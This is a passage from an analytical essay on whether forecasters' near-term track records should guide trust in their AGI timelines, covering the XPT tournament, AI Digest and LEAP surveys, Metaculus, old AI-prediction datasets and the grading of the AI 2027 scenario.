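where σ is the standard deviation of skill, ε is the standard deviation of luck on one question, and *n* is the number of independent questions. Transfer is the correlation between skill on the proxy questions and skill on the milestone. The model assumes that people differ in skill as much on one as on the other.

Suppose forecasters' true average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 and luck on one question has a standard deviation of 0.15. With 38 independent questions, reliability is about 40%. If transfer is 0.5, an observed lead of 0.05 then implies an expected lead of 0.01 on the milestone. With four questions, reliability is about 7%, and the same observed lead implies an expected lead of less than 0.002. If transfer is zero, the expected lead is zero regardless of the number of questions.

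Good evidence shows that some people are consistently better at forecasting over short periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues. They found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is a small part of the wait for a milestone that may be 20 years away.

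Forecasting skill can also fail to carry over from one type of question to another. AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But such systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. People may not have the same weakness.

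### The first XPT results

The XPT, the 2022 tournament for superforecasters and experts, was designed partly to test whether short-run accuracy correlates with particular long-run views. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, on subjects including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those outcomes with the forecasts.

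Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The last column below is the likelihood ratio, which is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio in favor of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
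| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If that one cause decided all four, the evidence is only about as strong as a single row, or roughly 3 to 1. The experts also thought a gold-level result by then was very unlikely, so their forecasts were better only by comparison.

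A further problem is that the Olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would win gold. It resolved by 2025 only because AI won gold early. Otherwise it would still be open, and a comparison limited to resolved questions would have given the superforecasters no credit for their caution. The same selection effect made Penny look better than Hannah in the simulation of product failures.

On climate technology, the superforecasters' caution helped them. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the experts expected 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Someone who expects slow change in every technology would have done badly on the AI questions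 and well on these, without special insight into either.

Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and wasn't statistically significant. A sample of the educated public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the 3rd percentile. Accuracy on these questions therefore distinguished serious forecasters from casual ones, but didn't distinguish the two groups of serious forecasters from each other.

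Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, both of which suit such rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. Even so, someone choosing whom to trust would have gained far more accuracy by combining everyone's forecasts than by picking the better group.

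### Why the missing correlation is weak evidence

In the XPT result most relevant to long-run forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' short-run accuracy had a correlation close to zero with their estimates of each long-run risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not differ consistently from the rest in their views of the risks up to 2100.

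The study could easily have missed a modest relationship between forecasting skill and beliefs about risk. This weakens any argument that concerned participants might base on accurate forecasters not being less worried, or that skeptics might base on their not being more worried. With the 40% reliability from the earlier example, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.13, because the scores partly reflect luck. A study of 169 people would find that statistically significant only about 37% of the time. The real reliability may well be lower, because some of the 38 questions shared causes.

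The score also combines questions on different subjects. A participant's sensible prediction that nuclear weapons would not be used is little evidence of how well that person understands AI. Limiting the score to AI questions would make it more relevant, but would leave only a few questions, whose answers mostly depend on the same thing.

The null result casts some doubt on an earlier XPT finding that participants who best predicted one another's forecasts gave much lower risk estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the bottom fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. If the best predictors gave lower estimates because they had better judgment in general, we would expect participants who were more accurate about real-world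 events to give lower estimates too, and so far they don't.

These correlations are between accuracy and estimates of risk, not arrival dates. Someone who thinks AGI is 99% likely by 2100 and would have a 1% chance of causing extinction puts the risk at about 1%. So does someone who thinks AGI is 10% likely by 2100 and would have a 10% chance of causing extinction. A correlation between accuracy and risk can't favor either of them, even though their timelines are very different.

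The tournament asked about dates separately. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The domain experts' median was 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2100, but only nine of them answered. A direct test of the inference would compare each person's accuracy with their date, but it would have very little statistical power with so few experts.

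### What 421 people expected of 2025

In a larger survey, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mostly through X and its newsletter, to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, analyzed the results with AI Digest and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. About three-quarters of respondents claimed some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so the survey mainly shows how well people with short timelines predicted the near future.

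Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer.

| Question | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking-contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
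| OSWorld, simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median benchmark forecasts were close to the actual results, except on Cybench. Epoch AI attributes that miss partly to forecasters who judged the tasks hard without extrapolating the trend, and partly to forecasters who expected companies to avoid publicizing high hacking scores.

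The near-perfect FrontierMath median is less impressive than it looks because it combined two groups of forecasts with opposite errors. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward. People who answered later also had better information, so their accuracy scores partly reflect when they answered.

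Forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Many respondents assumed it would double or triple each year, and the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. But even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents who expected AI to transform the world within a few years still underestimated the next year's revenue.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers from its models. The median forecasts of a higher rating were 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no outcome because OpenAI dropped the category.

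Across the seven questions in the table, the 80% ranges contained the outcome about 77% of the time, close to the 80% expected from good calibration. But the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes, so each outcome strongly affects this figure. If revenue had grown as most people expected, the figure could have been well above 80% without any forecaster being more skillful.

### Agreeing on benchmarks and disagreeing on dates

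Survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, so the proxy questions had some connection to the milestone. But neither group was clearly more accurate. On the benchmark questions, the pre-2030 group had an average accuracy score of −0.014 and the later group had +0.059, where higher is better. Epoch AI found that this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39), and it is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, from about −6 to 2.

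This result was almost unavoidable because benchmark scores in 2025 were close to the overall median forecast, so a group that guessed somewhat high and a group that guessed somewhat low had similar errors. Much faster or slower progress would have produced a larger difference between their errors.

Accuracy on near-term questions is harder to interpret when forecasters disagree about what benchmarks mean. Eli Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031 at the time, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark progress indicates progress toward high-level machine intelligence. Erdil can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think automating jobs depends mostly on other advances.

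Suppose one forecaster expects the milestone in 2031 and another expects it in 2055, but both give a 70% chance that AI will pass a difficult programming test next year. The likelihood ratio between them is 1 whether AI passes or fails. A thousand such questions would show whether each forecaster is good at predicting tests, but would give no reason to prefer 2031 to 2055. That would take a question on which their theories give different answers, such as whether companies will hand over whole months-long projects to AI.

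The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find such questions by asking people who disagree. It brought together 22 forecasters and experts, including a "concerned" group that put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a "skeptical" group that put it at 0.12%. They searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates the most. This exercise was also about risk, but it could work for dates. Lifland and Erdil could each write down how the answer to a question would move his median, and the most useful question would be one they both accept but answer differently.

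Measures of AI's practical effects seem promising because a milestone defined by the work AI does should affect them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that AI has become more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate that people with long timelines predict. An informal review on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had found a similar pattern in earlier forecasts, which underestimated benchmark progress and, to a lesser extent, overestimated economic indicators. In 2025, however, benchmark progress roughly matched forecasts and revenue far exceeded them. Forecasters can't simply correct for past bias if its direction keeps changing. Revenue is also an imperfect proxy, because companies could sell a great deal of AI that helps workers without replacing any of them.

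### The institute's expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now gathers near-term and long-run forecasts from the same people. Its *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answer new questions every month or so. If the panel continues as planned, it will build up individual track records on many AI questions. The XPT had too few AI questions to do this.

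One early result was far above the panel's forecast. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* appeared. A reader commented that the hard section had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The best earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems, so the underlying improvement was smaller than the scores suggested. With 15 problems, a model with a true success rate of one third will often score anywhere from 20% to 47%.

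The institute says it is keen to identify the panelists who were most accurate on near-term questions and see what they believe about other topics. Using accuracy on proxies to judge forecasts of milestones requires care. When a result is higher than nearly everyone expected, the most accurate forecasters are the ones who gave the highest numbers. They will probably also predict early dates for AGI, and someone could mistake their general optimism about AI for skill. It would be better to select forecasters using a mix of questions, some with results higher than expected and some with results lower, so that always guessing high would not score well.

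In April and May 2026, the panel forecast AGI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the experts' median is around 2057, when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

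The same survey asked about METR's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that an AI completes at a stated success rate. At 80% success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's median was therefore already too low, and the new record was 18 minutes below the experts' median and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so people who answered in the last few days may have known about Mythos.

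An end-of-year record above those medians would fit the pattern of forecasters underestimating AI benchmark results, but it wouldn't show that 2050 is too late. A panelist could raise their time-horizon forecast and, like Erdil, keep the same AGI date. The median expert on the panel expects AI to reach an 8-hour horizon at 80% success in 2030, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2028, so both groups expect almost two decades between that point and AGI. Most of the disagreement about AGI dates is about what happens in those decades.

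Superforecasters are not always more cautious than domain experts. Their median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts' in the XPT, but three years earlier on the 2026 panel. The definitions and the people differed, but superforecasters do seem to have changed their views. Among panelists who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 rose 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, while experts' rose 0.20. If superforecasters have learned from their earlier misses, their poor results on the 2022 AI questions are a worse guide to the accuracy of their current forecasts.

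### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Metaculus has a longer record, which it published in response to a critic who called its AI forecasts "near chance". The analysis covered 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI and 88 about a quantity or a date. It compared the community median with the "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to people with better past scores and then made the result more extreme. CRPS here ranges from 0 to 1, and lower scores are better in both columns.

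| Forecast | Brier score, yes/no questions | CRPS, quantities and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

A Brier score of 0.207 is closer to the baseline than to a perfect score, but that may be because the questions were hard. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 29% or 71% would score about 0.206. Metaculus ran a simulation in which the community's probabilities were exactly right, and those forecasts still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The critic's figure of 0.237 came from a smaller subset of the questions.

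On questions about quantities and dates, the lead over the baseline was too large to be luck. But that baseline spread its probability evenly over the allowed range, and anyone who knows a little about the subject can beat it. A comparison with trend extrapolation would have been a harder test, as the XPT showed.

The difference between the two Metaculus forecasts is more relevant here, because it partly tests whether giving weight to past accuracy helps. The weighted forecast scored better on yes/no questions (0.182, compared with 0.207) but slightly worse on questions about quantities and dates, which include AGI timelines. One of the analysts explained that the community had been overconfident on some of these questions, and that pushing its forecast further from the middle made this worse. The weighting itself may therefore have helped on both kinds of question, but its effect can't be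 distinguished from that of the push using the published scores.

Metaculus warns that a good record on AI questions in general doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. Its AI category included questions about laws, company strategies, export bans and the popularity of research fields. Someone who predicts such things well has probably learned to read the rules of a question and to avoid extreme probabilities. Those habits are useful for predicting AGI, but a forecaster can have them without knowing how many obstacles remain between current AI and AGI.

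### How much weight a record deserves

The best argument for using track records is that the alternatives are worse. Fame, seniority and a job at an AI company are all poor evidence of forecasting skill, and the educated public's results in the XPT show that careful forecasters do better on checkable questions. There are also hints that skill persists from one AI survey to the next. Epoch AI mentions that Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, finished 3rd of 421 in the 2025 survey, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, finished 14th. But Epoch AI chose them as examples, and equally experienced people may have finished much lower.

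Near-term questions test short AGI timelines much more severely than long ones. Someone who gives AGI a high chance of arriving by 2029 should also expect dramatic changes in 2027 and 2028. If those changes don't come, the forecaster's score drops and the short timeline becomes less credible. A forecast of 2060 is compatible with almost any result in the next two years. A good record that comes from avoiding risky near-term claims is not evidence for a late date.

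I find it hard to answer the objection that accuracy on near-term questions may not transfer to AGI timelines, because nobody can measure that transfer until AGI arrives.

By 2030, it will at least be possible to test forecasters over a longer period. On present evidence, it seems reasonable to give little weight to people who have forecast badly or never made checkable forecasts, and to average the forecasts of the rest. If one careful forecaster says 2035 and another says 2060, choosing the one who did slightly better on benchmark questions would mostly reward luck.

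### What the 2030 questions could add

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. They include American spending on computer research, labor force participation in rich countries, and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. These measures are closer than a mathematics benchmark to the economic effects in many definitions of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute will also be able to check whether the forecasters who were accurate on questions resolving by 2025 are still accurate over five to eight years. A strong correlation would be the best evidence yet that skill at AI questions lasts that long, and a weak one would be a reason to trust short-run records even less.

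One question, whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, comes close to asking about the milestone itself. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio favors the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it favors the superforecasters by 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, which is very weak evidence that they are the better forecasters.

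The question about the date of advanced AI is similarly lopsided. If the 90% ranges leave 5% at each end, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of arrival before 2035, and the experts gave 5% before 2029. An arrival by 2030 would be strong evidence for the experts' dates over the superforecasters'. If advanced AI has not arrived by then, both groups' forecasts would barely change, and the medians, 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters, would still be 16 and 30 years away.

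## Grading long-range forecasts and scenarios against what has happened so far

Some predictions of human-level AI gave dates that have already passed. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed 95 predictions made since 1950. These were the ones that gave a date, out of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected from the literature.

The predictions took many forms, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50% chance, or the median of a group of experts' predictions. If someone had predicted only partial AI or only superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

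Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 expert and 33 non-expert predictions of when AI would arrive. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, which they considered strong evidence that experts predict AI badly. The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away, which accounted for 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their time horizons were about the same as those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones and from past failures.

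### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the dataset didn't record who was an expert. It recorded how each person arrived at a date, and 62 predictions were labeled "expert authority". That label covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts said. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

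Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what the predictors did for a living.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look different, although some are very small. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the difference doesn't show that AGI researchers know more.

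AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes further corrections. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, and repeated predictions that one person had made within ten years. After a few additions, the dataset had 65 predictions. The mean date moved from 2040 to 2046, but the median stayed at 2030. The corrected data are also evidence against the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since the correlation between a person's age and the predicted wait was −0.017.

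The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems. AGI had not arrived by 2012, so none of the 95 predictions could have succeeded by then, and each had either failed or was still open. The fair score for a median, described earlier, counts how many years the predicted date fell before the evaluation date. In 2012, a prediction of 1990 scored 22 years, and predictions of 2030 and 2100 both scored zero. The data can therefore show that some predictions were too early, but not which of the others will be right.

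### Which old predictions people remember

Public statements are a biased sample of what people expected, because someone with a surprising view has more reason to publish it. AI Impacts compared the statements in the dataset with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates, and the typical difference was on the order of a decade.

The same bias can distort the history of the field. All six predictions made before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, the median wait in the dataset. If early and late predictors had been equally optimistic, there would have been a 1.6% chance of this. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* describes an early survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie in which the median answer from 63 respondents was 50 years, longer than in most modern surveys. Michie apparently offered no options between 20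 and 50 years, so the figure is rough. Still, someone who knew only the famous quotations would think early researchers were much more optimistic than they probably were.

AI Impacts concludes that AI predictions are probably less reliable than many other kinds of prediction but may still be fairly informative. The only substantial bias it considers plausible is a tilt toward early dates, which it attributes to optimists becoming experts and publishers preferring optimistic predictions.

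### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence about long-range forecasts on any subject and reports in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most arguments he found were anecdotal. People listed old forecasts that look prescient to argue that such forecasting is possible, or embarrassing failures to argue that it is not. He then searched for systematic studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them.

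Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Others that year predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that happened depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. A grader who knows how the internet developed can choose the meaning that makes the forecast look good or bad.

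Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. Two sources for the actual number disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and older.

Even when the outcome is clear, graders can rarely check the calibration of old forecasts, because few include probabilities. Graders also usually lack a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation made at the time, so they can't tell whether the forecasts were difficult. Muehlhauser adds that few forecasters expected anyone to check their work, that few studies can show which methods caused good results, and that past forecasts may differ from the ones people need now.

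Mullins (2018), a study funded by Open Philanthropy that aimed to grade at least 400 long-range forecasts, shows how much the results depend on the grading rules. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975, forecasters had said that certain deep-space antennas would be in place in 1985. The antennas had been in place since 1972, so Mullins recorded an error of 13 years. Another forecast put the employment rate of Canadian women at 55.2% in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, but the forecast counted as a failure because the rate had passed 55% in 1985. Some forecasts that something would not happen, such as one that fusion power would still be insignificant in 2000, received a timing error of zero although they named no event to time. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

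He thinks the best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) avoided most of these problems. Tetlock asked experts and non-experts for probabilities on carefully worded questions about politics and economics. The experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on questions one to two years ahead and about 16 points on longer questions, mostly three to five years ahead. Their forecasts explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes at the shorter range and 13% at the longer one. These declines are much smaller than people suggest when they cite the study as proof that expert forecasts become worthless after five years.

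Non-experts did about as well as experts on the longer questions. Their forecasts had an error of 14 points and explained the same 13% of the variation. This gives some support to Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion about expertise, although their own evidence for it was mistaken. But five years is short compared with the span of most AGI forecasts, and elections are a different subject from AI. The last of Tetlock's 25-year forecasts come due in 2026, so better evidence may soon be available.

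### The survey with 32 dated tasks

The AI Impacts surveys avoid some of Muehlhauser's obstacles because they ask for probabilities and dates on specific tasks. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. In 2023, Alexander graded their median dates as well as he could and counted six as too early and six as too late. The median for the history essay was 2023, which was exactly right.

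That comparison is biased toward finding that the forecast dates were too late, because a task with a median of 2026 could already have happened early but could not yet be overdue. A fairer check uses only the medians that had come due. Alexander's list has eleven medians of 2023 or earlier, and AI had done five of those tasks. If the medians were good, AI should have done at least half of them by then. Five is just short of that, so the researchers did reasonably well. AI had also done six of the 21 tasks with later medians.

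In 2022, AI Impacts asked the same questions in the same words, and the answers were much less accurate. By the time Alexander graded the 2022 survey, AI had done nine of the tasks earlier than the median forecasts and none later. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. AI had already done three of the tasks before the survey, including beating top poker players, which the researchers expected in 2027. ChatGPT did five more about three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. The order in which the researchers expected AI to do the tasks correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2.

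Alexander suspects that the researchers were mostly giving a wait that sounded reasonable. If people always say that a moderately hard task is six years away, forecasts made six years before the event will look excellent and those made a few months before it will look poor. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median task's predicted date moved three years later, half the six-year shift expected if respondents always gave the same wait. However, only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. Armstrong and Sotala's cluster of forecasts at 16 to 25 years could have the same cause.

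The 2016 survey may therefore have scored well partly because of when Alexander graded it. Two of its medians fall in 2024 and fifteen in 2026, so a grader at the end of 2026 could check 28 tasks instead of 11. Two later medians already look doubtful. The researchers expected AI to match the best contestants in the Putnam mathematics competition in 2051 and to prove publishable theorems in 2066, but AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

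### Turning *AI 2027* into a speed

A scenario tells a single story, with dates, about how events will unfold. *AI 2027* begins in April 2025 and includes many numbers, which makes it possible to check against reality. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* made that comparison.

For each measurable prediction, they estimated a "pace of progress", where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after the scenario began. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, which is a pace of one third when counted in whole months. Lifland later gave the group's figure as 44%, and exact dates within those months could explain the difference.

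| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | Two versions of the predicted curve | 1.04 times the pace of one, 0.66 times the pace of the other |
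| AI's speed-up of AI software research | A rise during 2025 | By the end of 2025, about the level the scenario began with |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

The coding-task measure has two results because the graph the group shared in April 2025 contained an error. Progress was a third slower than in that graph, but slightly faster than in a central run of the group's model from the same month.

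Seven of the authors' 15 predictions were about computing power, so averaging all 15 directly would have weighted the result heavily toward data centers. They instead averaged within categories and then across them, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the kind of average, and reported a headline figure of about 65%. Averaging the predictions directly would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. Grouping was sensible because they cared more about what AI could do than about how much hardware companies owned, but someone with a different interest could reasonably have reported 84%.

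In August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his single estimate. Some of the increase from the earlier 65% reflects real events. Lifland said that by spring revenue was further ahead of the scenario and valuations had roughly caught up with it. But AI Futures Project had also changed how it graded the research speed-up and dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which progress had been slow. The 10-point increase is no larger than the difference between two ways of averaging the February data.

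If the two figures were comparable, they would imply that progress had recently sped up. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the world covered about six months of the scenario in the nine months to the end of 2025. At 75%, it had covered 12 months by August 2026. It would then have covered the second six months in about seven months, a pace of nearly 90%.

### The speed-up of AI research

The biggest argument about these grades concerned "uplift", the factor by which AI tools speed up AI research. Uplift matters more than the other measures because it drives the scenario's later events. Faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. The blog Second Thoughts noted that the authors' own figure for uplift was only 17%, and argued that their 65% came mainly from less important measures such as benchmark scores and data centers.

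Kokotajlo replied that 17% did not mean progress had been 17% as fast as predicted. When the group wrote *AI 2027*, it overestimated how much AI tools were already speeding up research. That speedup had since grown at about the predicted rate, but from a lower starting point.

An invented example shows how this can produce such a low figure. Suppose a scenario starts with a 20% speed-up and adds two percentage points a month, reaching 38% after nine months. Later evidence suggests that the speed-up actually started at 5% and also rose by two points a month, reaching 23% after nine months. The scenario had reached 23% after 1.5 months, so the pace is 1.5 divided by nine, or about 17%.

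The scenario has a 68% speed-up in month 24. If the real trend continues, the speed-up will reach 68% after 31.5 months, which is 7.5 months late. Dividing 24 months by the 17% pace would give 144 months. When a forecast has the wrong starting point but the right growth rate, the error is a fixed delay, and dividing by the pace greatly exaggerates it.

Kokotajlo's explanation is good, and Second Thoughts corrected its post. Lifland's reply added some confusion by calling the pace "17% slower" than predicted, which would mean 83% of the predicted pace and doesn't fit Kokotajlo's account. Even after the correction, the authors were wrong about how useful AI was when they wrote. Lifland acknowledged that uplift is hard to observe. A METR study suggested that AI sped programmers up by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of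 four in an April 2026 survey, and Kokotajlo settled on two. These figures are for coding, and the effect on research as a whole is smaller because researchers also need computing power.

Because these estimates are so far apart, the authors' grade depends largely on their own judgment. *AI 2027* has uplift reaching 1.9 by the end of 2026. The November report by Lifland and colleagues, discussed earlier, estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. If the two numbers measure roughly the same thing, the scenario was much closer on uplift than the 17% suggested.

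### From a pace to a date

The authors use the pace to predict when the rest of the scenario will happen. They count the months from the start of the scenario to an event and divide by the pace. For an event in April 2027, 24 months after the start, the dates are:

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Months from April 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average, February | 41 | September 2028 |
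| 65% | Headline figure, February | 37 | April 2028 |
| 75% | Kokotajlo's figure, August | 32 | December 2027 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions, February | 29 | August 2027 |
| 90% | Top of the August range | 27 | June 2027 |

AI Futures Project applied the same arithmetic to the scenario's "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence. Takeoff takes up the year 2027 in *AI 2027*, but at 65% of the scenario's pace it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August, the group divided the scenario's 1.75-year wait for fully automated coding by 75%, which placed that milestone in mid-2027.

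The division is correct if reality is slower than the scenario by the same factor at every stage. Suppose the world takes 37 months to make the progress that takes 24 months in the scenario, and this ratio holds at every level of AI ability. Then the feedback from better AI to faster research also starts later and runs more slowly by the same ratio. The method can therefore work even when progress accelerates in the scenario, but it fails if the reasons for the slower pace change along the way.

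One alternative is to assume a fixed delay. After nine months at 65% of the scenario's pace, the world was about three months behind. If it had then kept up with the scenario, the event predicted for month 24 would have come in month 27. At a constant 65% pace, it would have come in month 37.

Progress could also fall further behind. Companies have been increasing their computing power and staff very quickly, and the AI Futures Project expects that growth to slow over the next few years. If AI takes longer than in the scenario to reach a given level, more of the work has to happen after the slowdown. Accounting for this effect alone moves the takeoff in the group's model from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030.

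The most serious possibility is that the feedback turns out much weaker or stronger than in the scenario. Most of the acceleration in *AI 2027* happens in 2027, but the February grades measure progress in 2025, when the scenario included little feedback to test. One reader of Second Thoughts complained that the scenario is two stories, normal progress until early 2027 and then an enormous jump, and that success on the first doesn't imply success on the second. The blogger similarly argued that people who expect an AI explosion and people who expect complications would make the same predictions until AI was already very strong. Lifland objected that useful evidence would appear before then, and the blogger softened the claim, saying that the predictions don't diverge "much". But Lifland's own group doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the takeoff would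 begin in 2027.

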